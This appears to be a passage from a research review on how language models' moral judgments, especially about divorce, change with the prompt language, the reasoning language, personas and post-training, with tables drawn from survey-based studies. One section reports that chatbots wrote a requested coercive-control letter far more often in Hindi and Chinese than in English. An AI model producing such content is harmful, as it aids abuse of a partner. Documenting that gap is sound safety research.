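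Attempts to train a model to match a particular population have had mixed results. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that AceGPT-7B, a model post-trained on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab survey values. The test had only ten questions, in English, so it is weak evidence that such training fails. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) trained a Polish model on survey answers from the five demographic groups it described worst. The training reduced the measured bias by 16.8 percent, and the model described all five groups more accurately. But the error shifted to other groups, and the model now described older Chinese people worst instead of older Americans.

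### How much each stage explains

The results of the three main experiments seem to conflict, probably because the training data differed. In *Value Drifts*, the example answers set the lean. In the mixture study, a model's answers follow whatever opinions its latest training contains. In the reward-model study, a lean from pretraining remains after tens of thousands of comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers to the same questions they later asked, or to close rewordings. Christian and colleagues used comparisons of which reply was better in general, not whether freedom matters more than love. Ordinary preference data had little effect on stances in *Value Drifts* for much the same reason.

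Together, the results suggest that a model keeps its lean from pretraining until later training clearly addresses the issue. If a developer's examples often discuss divorce and mostly accept it, the model will probably accept it too, whatever the base model's tendency. If the examples never mention divorce, the model's answer is more likely to combine the lean from pretraining with habits learned from other examples, such as avoiding controversy. Preference training may then change only the tone, unless raters regularly choose between replies that disagree about divorce.

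How much each training stage contributes to a verdict depends on the data used at each stage, so there are no fixed percentages. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of base model accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in how reward models ranked words, but that figure doesn't apply to verdicts. Even comparing a model's answers before and after post-training is difficult. The base models in the mixture study chose the first option listed on at least 95 percent of the questions, so their multiple-choice answers can't be used to infer their values.

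None of the three experiments varied views on divorce across national cultures. Liu and colleagues varied the opinions of groups within the United States, Bhatia and colleagues varied support for and opposition to broad positions, and Christian and colleagues varied the base model and the amount and source of preference data. Nobody has shown that a mixture of German and Indian answers about divorce behaves like a mixture of Democratic and Republican ones, though it would be reasonable to expect. If the Indian answers were in Hindi and the German ones in German, the model could learn to give a different verdict in each language instead of siding with the majority in both.

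## Why the answer changes with the language

Training on different opinions in different languages is only one way that the prompt's language could affect a model's answer about divorce. The table lists five possible causes and what researchers should find if each one contributes.

| Candidate cause | What to expect if it is correct |
|---|---|
| The text in each language expresses different views | Verdicts lean towards the views of the people who wrote the text, and most models shift in the same direction |
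| The model reasons in a different language | Changing the reasoning language changes the verdict even when the question stays the same |
| The words for divorce differ in legal or religious meaning | The difference shrinks when the question describes the act instead of naming it |
| The model has weaker skill in some languages | Answers in those languages are less accurate and less consistent, even on questions unrelated to culture |
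| Post-training is uneven across languages | Refusals, warnings and evasions differ between languages, in ways that vary by developer |

These causes can overlap. A model trained on little Hindi text may read Hindi badly, and its developer may also have written few Hindi examples for post-training. Comparing its English and Hindi answers can't separate the two causes, so the most useful studies change one thing at a time.

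### Story language and reasoning language

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a user switches from English to Chinese, the reasoning may switch too, and either change could alter the verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested the two separately by adding mismatched conditions, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning.

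The researchers used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, along with 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese test. Language models translated the posts into Chinese and the dilemmas into English. The models being tested then judged whether each narrator had acted wrongly. To set the reasoning language, the researchers told the model "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or the same for English.

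Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, completed all four conditions. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, could not reason in Chinese even when told to.

Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of narrators a model condemns when the story language is s and the reasoning language is r. With E for English and C for Chinese, the two effects are

story effect = ( |Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)| ) / 2

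reasoning effect = ( |Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)| ) / 2

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a change counts, not its direction. Ernie, a Chinese model, gave these results on the Reddit stories:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Its story effect is (2.5 + 2.8) / 2, or about 2.7 percentage points, and its reasoning effect is (21.2 + 26.5) / 2, or about 23.9 points. Averaged over all nine models, the reasoning language moved judgments of the Reddit stories by 7.2 points and the story language moved them by 3.5. The averages for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. When the researchers replaced the Chinese translations of the Reddit stories with ones from Google Translate, the averages over eight models were 7.8 and 3.4 points.

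Models were usually more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. In one Reddit story, the narrator tells their parents that their brother has a secret daughter, and the brother blames the narrator for his possible divorce. A model condemned the narrator for violating the brother's privacy when both the story and the reasoning were in English. When both were in Chinese, it excused the narrator because they had acted out of concern for "family truth and responsibility".

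### How firm the reasoning effect is

Some of the difference between 7.2 and 3.5 comes from models that did not follow instructions. Six of the nine models nearly always reasoned in English about Chinese stories when told to. For those six, across both sets of stories, the language of reasoning had an effect of 5.2 points and the language of the story had an effect of 3.5. DeepSeek, Grok and Ernie followed this instruction less often, and the language of reasoning had a much larger effect on them.

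Ernie's results also raise doubts about what the instruction changed. On the Chinese dilemmas, Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English. Yet it condemned 43.6 percent of narrators when given that instruction, and 31.5 percent when told to reason in Chinese. If the written reasoning stayed in Chinese, its language can't explain the increase, which may have come from telling Ernie that it was a native English speaker.

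Li and colleagues tried to separate language from persona by telling three models to judge 30 stories, answering in Chinese but keeping the moral standards they would apply in English. With this instruction, Ernie's Chinese verdicts differed from its English ones on 37 percent of the stories, down from 50 percent. Qwen's rate fell from 29 to 25 percent and Claude's from 12 to 8. The instruction removed part of the effect, but 30 stories are too few to say how much.

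The headline averages do not match the percentages published for each model, which give effects of about 11.3 points for reasoning language and 7.2 for story language on the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese dilemmas. Reasoning language has the larger effect in both calculations, but the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

Individual verdicts, however, changed at least as often with the story language as with the reasoning language. Averaged over the nine models, changing the story language reversed 18.3 percent of the verdicts on Reddit stories, and changing the reasoning language reversed 17.8 percent. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 16.1 and 13.1 percent. Reversals caused by the story language went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the totals, whereas 68 percent of the reversals between English and Chinese reasoning on the Reddit stories were towards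 leniency. The reasoning language therefore has more influence on how harsh a model is overall, but either language can change the answer a user gets about a particular marriage. Some reversals may have nothing to do with language, since models also contradict themselves when a researcher rewords a question in English.

The length of the reasoning may also affect the verdict. Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as English reasoning, and shorter reasoning was associated with more lenient verdicts. But a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter, so it is unclear whether the models reasoned less in Chinese.

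The study covers only English and Chinese, relies on translated stories, and controls only the reasoning that a model writes out, which may differ from the computation that produces its verdict. The results therefore don't show whether reasoning in Hindi or Arabic would make a model more lenient, or whether the findings apply to a direct question about divorce.

### Personas and a Japanese war game

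Asking a model to play a native speaker of a language affects its advice differently from having it answer in that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online advice forum. In one condition, the models answered in one of 12 languages other than English, and the researchers translated the answers back into English. In the other, the models answered in English as a native speaker of one of those languages.

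Models playing a native speaker recommended confronting the other person more often, and recommended less direct approaches, such as mediation or compromise, less often. For example, when a user complained of a boyfriend who answered all criticism with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 suggested gentler wording in Korean than in English as a Korean speaker. Won and Hu warn that neither version is evidence of how Koreans would handle the problem. Because persona and language can affect answers differently, an instruction in the reasoning experiment that includes both can't show which one had the effect.

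Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, ran an experiment in Japanese without the persona, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in but not calling it a native speaker. In a war game, the model advised the stronger side, which was going to win anyway, on whether to launch a nuclear strike. It played the game 30 times in each condition.

| | English reasoning | Japanese reasoning |
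|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The same formulas give a reasoning effect of about 65 points and a prompt effect of about 22. This is better evidence that reasoning in another language can change a decision, at least in one model. But deciding on a nuclear strike is very different from judging divorce, and in a wider test without the reasoning instruction, five of nine models showed no language effect. Those five launched in most runs in every language. Similarly, if a model already consistently answers that divorce is acceptable, changing the language may make no difference.

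### Different views in different languages

If the text in each language reflects its writers' views, a model's moral verdicts should differ between languages in ways that reflect those writers' lives. Powdthavee (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* Where officials are corrupt and courts unreliable, people may write more forgivingly about bribery or tax evasion, and a model could learn that attitude along with the language.

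Both of the paper's studies used nine languages: Danish, Bengali, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai and Indonesian. Danish speakers have the best-rated institutions in the sample, and Bengali speakers have the worst-rated by corruption score. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, rated how acceptable various acts were on a scale from 1 to 5. Powdthavee preregistered both studies, publishing the hypotheses and planned tests before collecting the data.

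In the first study, 15 scenarios openly named an institutional issue, such as paying an official to get a permit, and nine control scenarios concerned private matters, such as deceiving a friend. For each scenario, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each of the nine languages and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. This spread averaged 0.188 for the institutional scenarios and 0.200 for the controls, although the hypothesis implied that it would be larger for the institutional scenarios. Prompt language accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in about 48,000 ratings.

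Powdthavee suspected that words like "bribe" triggered a uniform response learned in post-training. The second study therefore added ambiguous versions of the institutional scenarios, which described the situation without naming the problem. The table gives the p-value for each main test, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

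| Test in the second study | Status | p |
|---|---|---|
| Languages differ more on ambiguous than on explicit scenarios | Main comparison | .086 |
| Languages differ more on ambiguous than on control scenarios | Secondary, planned | .007 |
| Languages differ more on explicit than on control scenarios | Secondary, planned | .142 |
| Languages whose speakers have less similar institutions differ more on ambiguous scenarios | Planned | .206 |
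| The same test without Chinese | Chosen after seeing the results | .033 |
| The link with institutions is stronger for ambiguous than for explicit scenarios | Planned | .036 |

This is weak support. The main comparison was not statistically significant, and the link between ambiguous scenarios and real institutions appeared only when Chinese was left out, which raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.52. Haslett and colleagues had given a reason to treat Chinese differently, since they found that models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people even in Chinese. But Powdthavee brought in this reason only after Chinese had failed to fit the pattern, and leaving out one language that doesn't fit from a sample of nine can easily produce a correlation. Powdthavee therefore treats the eight-language result as a hypothesis for a new study.

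The two significant planned results also have problems. The calculation behind p = .036 treats the 36 pairs of languages as independent, although each language appears in eight of them. The secondary comparison (p = .007) used one translation of the ambiguous scenarios but two of the controls. Averaging over two translations could have smoothed out quirks of wording and made the languages look more alike on the controls. Powdthavee also planned to correct for running several tests but did not do so.

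None of the scenarios involved divorce. If the explanation is right, a survey question that names divorce might get the same answer in every language, while a story about an unhappy couple might get different ones, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Political questions provide another reason to doubt that each language brings its own fixed outlook. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of 16 languages and 14 topics, found that two languages could be far apart on one topic and close together on the next, with no consistent lean for any language. A model that had absorbed a generally conservative outlook from a language's text should lean the same way on many related topics.

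Text in a language may also omit norms that its speakers take for granted. *CARE* (2025) found that models usually answered questions about a culture better in its own language. But web searches about everyday norms returned better information in English, probably because outsiders write down what locals consider obvious. Indians may likewise have little reason to explain in Hindi that their neighbours disapprove of divorce.

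### The English advantage

Weak language skill could produce differences that look cultural. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid and colleagues tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. As expected, the models did best in English on dilemmas that English speakers had written and judged. They also did best in English on UniMoral, which has 194 dilemmas per language and takes both the dilemmas and the human judgments from speakers of each language. Translation and English speakers' judgments could not have favoured English on UniMoral.

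| Language | Score against native speakers' majority judgments |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The score is weighted F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. If the correct answers were evenly split between two options, random guessing would score about 0.5, and always choosing the same option would score about 0.33. The Hindi score is about what a model would get by ignoring the dilemmas and always choosing the same option, so it is more likely to reflect a failure to handle the task than a considered disagreement with Hindi speakers.

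The lower Russian score may have a different cause, since a model can understand a language well and still disagree with its speakers. On UniMoral, the models' answers in English, Spanish and Russian differed from one another in only 9 to 13 percent of cases. If the answers barely changed between English and Russian but matched Russian judgments less often, the score was probably lower partly because Russian speakers judged the cases differently from English speakers.

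On a Chinese test of dilemmas judged by Chinese speakers, the models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Using the judges' own language gave the models no advantage. But with scores near 0.5, the test seems to have been hard for the models in every language, so the order of the languages is less informative.

The explanations differed less between languages than the judgments did. Qwen3.5, the strongest model overall, mainly weighed consequences in every language except Hindi, where it relied more on duties and rules. Farid and colleagues compare this with a search of the training text of another model, OLMo 2, which found that the model's wording in each language mostly matched documents in that language. They conclude that similar moral reasoning can come from different text. That conclusion needs caution because the two results come from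 different models, and because a search for identical phrases will mostly find documents in the same language, wherever the model's views came from.

Forcing a model to reason in a weaker language can lower its performance. In *MET* (2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 2.17 points lower on a multilingual moral test when it had to reason in the language of the question. According to *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), models generally reason better in English, but they sometimes introduce errors when they translate the question into it. Poor language skill is unlikely to explain Ernie's leniency in Chinese, however, because Chinese is presumably one of its strongest languages.

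### Words for divorce

There is no direct evidence on whether the words for divorce affect models' answers, but they might. The Arabic *talaq*, for example, has the narrower sense of repudiation by the husband.

Ordinary translation can also change the morally relevant facts of a story, even when both versions make sense. In one of the Reddit posts that Li and colleagues translated, the narrator had bought a house four years earlier. The Chinese version adds that this was "before marriage", which could affect who readers think has a claim to the house. The narrator's wish not to marry again became a wish not to "receive certificate again", a reference to the official marriage document.

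Touchent proposes that vocabulary explains why models reasoning in Japanese are more restrained. The Japanese prefix *hibaku* marks people and things irradiated by an atomic bomb. It forms single words for survivors, pianos and streetcars, where English uses phrases. A model that reasons in Japanese might therefore connect nuclear weapons more readily with their victims. This is a guess, since the experiment did not vary the words, and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or survivors of the bombing.

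A researcher could easily test this idea for divorce by asking a model in Arabic about *talaq*, then about a court ending a marriage at both spouses' request, and asking the matching questions in English. If vocabulary is the cause, the model's moral judgments in the two languages should differ less on the court question than on the *talaq* question.

### Piper's uniform answers

A journalist's test in October 2025 found much less variation than these studies might suggest. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 15 questions based on the World Values Survey. Some came straight from the survey and others were requests for advice. Professional translators put the questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and each model answered each question three times in each of the six languages, including English.

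The answers were mostly liberal and secular in every language. The models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. They told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault. ChatGPT advised support and an open mind in every language when a parent who did not accept that their son was gay asked what to say to him. None of the answers Piper describes is about divorce.

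Open-ended questions produced more variation. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, which weakens the case for a cultural explanation. Piper concludes that people are too quick to attribute random variation to culture. Three answers per question are enough to find a model that behaves very differently in Hindi, but not to measure a small shift.

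Piper suggests that the models may have been reasoning in English. In a chat window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 visibly thought about a question in English and then translated its answer. If the reasoning language strongly influences the verdict, a model that always reasons in English should give similar verdicts whatever language the user writes in.

Models may give similar answers in different languages because they often reason in English. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored the political histories of five countries in English and in local languages. They often reasoned in English even when prompted in another language, and their scores changed little between languages. But developers partly choose the reasoning language in post-training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes developers who reward models for keeping to one language,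 because models otherwise drift into English or Chinese partway through. A later version of a chatbot could therefore give answers that vary more between languages if its developer made it reason in the user's language.

English reasoning can't explain all of the uniformity, though. GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage, yet like the other models it gave much the same answers across languages. Piper also ran most of the questions through a programming interface, where Claude may not have reasoned as it did in the chat window. Haslett and colleagues, whose study did include divorce, told models to reply only with a number and found that switching between English and Chinese made little difference. A bias shared across languages would explain both results, whether it came from English text, post-training or both.

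### Uneven post-training

Most of the exceptions in Piper's test involved caution. When a user asked in English about attending a protest that their sister thought was dangerous, DeepSeek helped the user reassure her. In Chinese, it also tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT gave advice on protesting in both languages, so Chinese alone can't explain the difference.

Powdthavee found a similar pattern in DeepSeek's ratings. In the first study, its average rating for the institutional scenarios was 2.36 in Chinese, compared with 2.84 for four Western models. In English, the averages were closer, at 2.71 and 2.94. Political restrictions that apply mainly in Chinese would explain both the ratings and the advice about the protest. They would be less likely to affect answers about divorce.

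Refusals also varied by language. If a model refused a borderline question one or two times out of three in English, it usually answered that question in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, although French users also got refusals.

Safety behaviour can vary far more between languages than Piper's question about a violent husband suggests. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) tested chatbots on coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other's life. Five of the chatbots wrote the letter the user requested in 30 percent of English replies, 64 percent of Hindi replies and 80 percent of Chinese replies. Half of all the Hindi and Chinese replies were letters with nothing to soften them, compared with 11 percent of the English replies.

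The models may have learned from English examples when to hold back and not applied the lesson as well in other languages. Weak language skill seems a less likely explanation, because the replies in Hindi and Chinese were not significantly worse at recognizing the abuse. Piper's question described an assault openly, while coercive control is harder to spot. Perhaps models respond uniformly to obvious cues and vary more without them, as Powdthavee proposes for bribery.

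Questions about divorce rarely call for a refusal, but uneven post-training across languages could still affect how models answer them. A chatbot might tell an English-speaking user that the decision is personal but tell a Hindi-speaking user that divorce is wrong, because its training in avoiding moral judgments was mostly in English.

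## Whether answers in a language match the people who speak it

A model can give different answers about divorce in Hindi and English without its Hindi answer being any closer to what Indians think. Researchers can measure how much a model's answers vary between languages without any other data, but to measure how well the answers match speakers' views, they also need a survey of those speakers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale warn in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model skilled in a language does not necessarily represent its speakers' culture appropriately.

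Changing the language can shift two models' answers in opposite directions. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), users named their country and wrote either in English or in their native language. Writing in the native language made Claude's replies more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. Both models could have moved towards the speakers' views only if, in English, Claude's replies were more individualist than those views and Gemini's were more collectivist.

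*Clash of Languages* compared the positions that models treated as politically neutral in 16 languages with the answers that speakers of those languages gave to the World Values Survey. It found no significant relation on any of the 11 topics, but with only 16 languages, the test could have missed a moderate one.

### GPT-4o-mini in the languages of the surveys

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 13 justifiability questions. The questions appear in both the World Values Survey and its sister project, the European Values Study. They took the wording from the official questionnaires in every language interviewers had used, asked each question ten times per language, and averaged the ratings. The prompts named no country, so the answers were the model's own moral judgments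 rather than estimates of what people in a particular country think.

They then calculated how far apart each pair of languages was:

distance = √(average squared difference between the two sets of answers)

The answers differed substantially between languages, but languages with similar answers often came from different families. That isn't evidence against cultural fit, because people who speak related languages (English and Hindi, for example, are distantly related) can disagree about divorce.

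To compare the model with people, the researchers gave each country a score based on the model's answers in the languages used for that country's interviews. Canada's score, for example, gives the English answer 77 percent of the weight and the French answer 23 percent. The scores matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

The researchers also measured the distance between every pair of countries, once in the surveys and once in the model's answers. Western and non-Western countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys. Countries within each group tended to be slightly farther apart in the model's answers, except for those that share a language.

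To see which questions caused this, they grouped questions on which the model's errors followed a similar pattern across countries.

| Group | Questions | Model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-civic norms | Benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribery | Stricter, with almost no difference between countries |
| Personal and bioethical | Divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to Western opinion in every language |
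| Public and social order | Suicide, prostitution, death penalty | More accepting than people outside the West, mixed within it |
| Political violence | One question | More accepting, with larger differences between countries |

Vicario and colleagues attribute most of the convergence between Western and other countries to the personal and bioethical questions. But their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the errors outside the West. In the results section, they describe the differences on these questions as mostly negative and write that the model was more restrictive than local people. In the appendix, they subtract the model's rating from the survey's, so a negative difference should mean that the model was more permissive.

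The paper's phrase "more restrictive" is almost certainly a slip. People in Western countries are more accepting of divorce and the other acts in this group, and the model's answers clustered around Western levels, so they were too permissive for countries where people are less accepting. The negative sign of the differences isn't enough to show this, because the paper also calls the differences negative on tax cheating, where the model was stricter.

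The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because models of its generation were widely used. It is now an old model, and the results may not hold for current ones.

### One language, several countries

Vicario and colleagues' method produces one answer per question and language. Interviewers used only Arabic in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, so these countries all get the same scores. Twelve Spanish-speaking countries and territories, from Argentina to Venezuela, also share one set of scores. The model could not have reproduced any disagreement within either group.

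Shared languages also account for some of the convergence between Western and other countries. In Kenya, 86 percent of the interviews were in English and 14 percent in Swahili. Suppose the model rates divorce at 7 in English, which would also be Britain's score. Even if it gave the lowest possible rating in Swahili, Kenya's score would be

0.86 × 7 + 0.14 × 1 = 6.2

That is close to the average for Europe and North America (6.5), whatever Kenyans think.

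This is a problem for users as well as researchers. Nigerians condemn divorce far more often than Kenyans or Americans do, but if someone from each country types the same English question, a model that knows nothing else about them has no basis for giving them different answers.

Spanish is spoken in two regions whose average ratings of divorce differ by 1.3 points. If Spain is typical of its region, any single answer in Spanish will be at least 0.65 points from one of the two averages.

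It can be hard to judge whether an answer in Arabic matches people's views even in one country. In Pew's 2013 survey, Egyptians were no more likely than Germans to call divorce unacceptable, but on the World Values Survey's justifiability scale, Egypt averages about 5.0 and Germany 7.4. An Arabic answer of 7 would therefore look too permissive for Egypt by the World Values Survey, but less clearly so by Pew's. Arab countries also differ from one another, and models have missed a difference in everyday norms between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in both Arabic and English.

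To measure how well a model's answers in a shared language match the views of its speakers, researchers first have to decide whose views count. An average weighted by the number of English speakers would give Nigeria far more influence than New Zealand, while an average of countries would treat them equally. Researchers could also group people by the language of their interview, comparing Kenyans interviewed in English with those interviewed in Swahili, but people aren't always interviewed in the language they speak at home. According to Liu and colleagues, who compared models with opinion in 66 countries, the World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into languages that are the first language of at least 15 percent of a country's population, so speakers of smaller languages have to answer in another one.

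### Changing the language or naming the culture

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, separated the effect of the language from the effect of naming a culture. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, on 63 items from the World Values Survey and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's questionnaire on cultural values. They paired each of 11 languages with one country, such as Arabic with Egypt and English with the United States.

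Each model answered in three main conditions:

- in each language, from the perspective of "a human";
- in each language, from the perspective of a person from the paired country;
- in English, from the perspective of a person from each country.

The researchers ran each prompt 12 times. They also tried prompts that didn't specify a perspective, but left them out of the main analysis because the models sometimes answered as AI systems. GPT-4's answers about leisure time, for example, sometimes stated that it didn't need any.

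The table shows how much the models' answers varied between countries and how closely they followed people's answers. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The correlations are averages over the ten models, and the overall correlations exclude questions with little variation.

| World Values Survey questions | People | Language changed | Language changed, culture named | Culture named in English |
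|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation, all questions | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Correlation with people, all questions | – | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Variation, divorce | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Correlation with people, divorce | – | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Switching the language changed the answers about divorce more than naming the culture in English did, but those changes were much less related to national opinion. A researcher who measured only how much the answers changed would have concluded that switching the language was the better way to get culturally specific answers.

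Individual models differed widely. Gemini's correlation on divorce was −0.35 when only the language changed and 0.73 when English prompts named the culture. Llama's was 0.60 with the language change and 0.50 with the named culture. A correlation across 11 countries has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so most of the results for single models are uncertain.

Naming the culture also changes the kind of answer requested. The prompt "Reply from the perspective of an Indian person" calls for the answer an Indian person would give, whereas a Hindi prompt that mentions only a human perspective is closer to a request for the model's own judgment. The higher correlations when the culture is named suggest that the models had learned something about national opinion that the language alone didn't bring out. But a user who asks in Hindi whether divorce is wrong won't usually tell the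 model to answer as an Indian.

### The divorce scores by country

The preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) gives average ratings of divorce on the justifiability scale. The models' averages combine all ten models and all three conditions.

| Country | People | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 8.19 | 6.93 | −1.26 |
| Germany | 7.40 | 6.92 | −0.48 |
| Japan | 6.80 | 6.03 | −0.77 |
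| United States | 6.60 | 7.03 | +0.43 |
| Brazil | 6.22 | 6.78 | +0.56 |
| Russia | 6.10 | 6.67 | +0.57 |
| Egypt | 4.98 | 5.66 | +0.68 |
| Turkey | 4.40 | 5.84 | +1.44 |
| China | 3.75 | 6.92 | +3.17 |
| Iran | 3.65 | 6.11 | +2.46 |
| India | 3.10 | 5.86 | +2.76 |

The models were more permissive than people in eight of the 11 countries, and the gap was by far the largest in China, India and Iran. This supports the permissive reading of the GPT-4o-mini results. The models were stricter than people in the other three countries, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, so their answers did not differ from people's by a fixed amount everywhere.

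National averages range over 5.1 points among people but only 1.4 points among the models. For each extra point of acceptance in a country, the models' rating rose by about 0.18 points on average. Their average error was 1.33 points, only slightly better than the 1.39 points they would have had by answering 6.1 every time, regardless of language or culture. These figures overstate the effect of language, because two of the three conditions named the culture.

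### The countries that remained the default

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared the models' pattern of answers to 23 questions with the pattern in each country. Whatever language the models used, their answers most resembled those from the same four countries. When only the language changed, the average correlation was 0.75 with Germany, 0.73 with the United States, 0.71 with the Netherlands and 0.68 with Japan. Brazil came next at 0.35, and India was last at 0.10.

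Answers in Arabic correlated at 0.26 with Egyptian views, but at 0.69 with both German and American views. Answers in Hindi correlated at 0.25 with Indian views and 0.70 with American ones. The models matched Russian views less well when answering in Russian than they did, on average, in the other languages.

Naming a culture in the prompt helped more for some cultures than for others. English prompts that named an Arab perspective raised the correlation with Egyptians' answers to 0.48. English prompts that named an Indian perspective gave a correlation of only 0.20 with Indians' answers, lower than Hindi prompts that named no perspective.

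This default includes Japan, so "Western" doesn't quite describe it. Japanese people's answers correlate at 0.87 with Germans', so a model that resembles one group will tend to resemble the other. The Chinese and European models had the same default as the American ones. Similarly, Haslett and colleagues found that models given Chinese prompts were still closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

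Two newer studies, neither of them about divorce, also cast doubt on the idea that models express local views when prompted in the local language. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) gave Saudi and American personas to JEV, a model that assigns probabilities to answer options instead of writing text, and compared its answers with Hofstede's national scores. The personas moved JEV's answers 87 percent of the way toward the real difference between the countries in English, but only 62 percent in Arabic. Even so, the overall mismatch was about 60 percent as large as the real difference in both languages, mostly because JEV reversed the two countries on long-term orientation.

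*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested four models' reports of what people in 16 societies consider appropriate. Asking in local languages reduced the errors slightly and recovered 22 to 69 percent of the variation between societies that was missing from the English answers. To check whether this extra variation was accurate, the researchers asked about four of the societies in each of four languages. They found that it was accurate for two of the models but not for the other two.

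### What would show cultural fit

To show fit, researchers have to know which way an answer should move. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton thesis on eight models and eight countries, separates the question of whether prompts move a model from whether they move it in the correct direction. For a single question, a simple measure is

share of gap closed = (answer in the language − answer in English) / (speakers' average − answer in English)

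Suppose a model rates divorce at 7.0 in English. The survey averages below are real and the model's answers are invented.

| Language and country | People's average | Model's answer | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, Turkey | 4.40 | 4.4 | 100% |
| Hindi, India | 3.10 | 5.9 | 28% |
| Dutch, Netherlands | 8.19 | 5.9 | −92% |
| Japanese, Japan | 6.80 | 7.0 | 0% |

The model rates divorce 1.1 points less acceptable in Hindi and Dutch than in English. This brings its answer closer to Indian opinion but further from Dutch opinion, which is more accepting of divorce than the English answer. The Japanese rating is the same as the English one and only 0.2 points from Japanese public opinion. Researchers therefore need to report how far each answer remains from public opinion as well as the share of the English answer's gap that was closed, particularly when that gap was small.

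Testing a model only on divorce is not enough, because it might become stricter about everything in Hindi and match Indian views on divorce by luck. A better test includes questions on which Indians are more accepting than Americans. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that Indians rate parents beating children as more acceptable (3.61) than Americans do (1.99). A model that reflects these differences should be stricter about divorce in Hindi than in English, but more lenient about parents beating children.

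The ten models' ratings shifted in the right direction on both questions, but not far enough. Their ratings for India and the United States differed by about a third of the real gap on each question. Their ratings for China and the United States differed by about 39 percent of the real gap on beating children, but only 4 percent on divorce. Averaging the two questions would have hidden how inaccurate the models were about Chinese opinion on divorce. Most of these prompts named the culture, so language alone can't explain the shift.

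Researchers should also check that the questions mean the same thing in each language, since even official translations can differ. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that "having casual sex" in the World Values Survey became sex with frequently changing partners in German and sex outside marriage in Arabic. A model, like a person, could answer these versions differently because they mean different things.

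If several countries share a language, the test needs to include more than one of them. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this with newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It pairs Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, English with Britain, Kenya and the United States, and Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Within each set the language stays the same, so any difference in a model's answers must come from the country named in the prompt or from chance.

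## How to tell a learned norm from a distorted one

A model that puts Indians' average rating of divorce at 5.9 on the justifiability scale is wrong, because the survey average is 3.1. But one wrong figure doesn't show what kind of mistake the model makes. It may rate divorce too high for every country, place every country too close to the world average, or confuse accepting countries with disapproving ones. It may also be describing the views of ten years ago in countries where opinion has since changed. To tell these mistakes apart, researchers have to compare the model's estimates for many countries.

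### Four errors and their measures

| Error | What the model gets wrong | Measure | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong level | Its figures are too high or too low on the whole | Average of (model's figure − survey's figure) | 0 |
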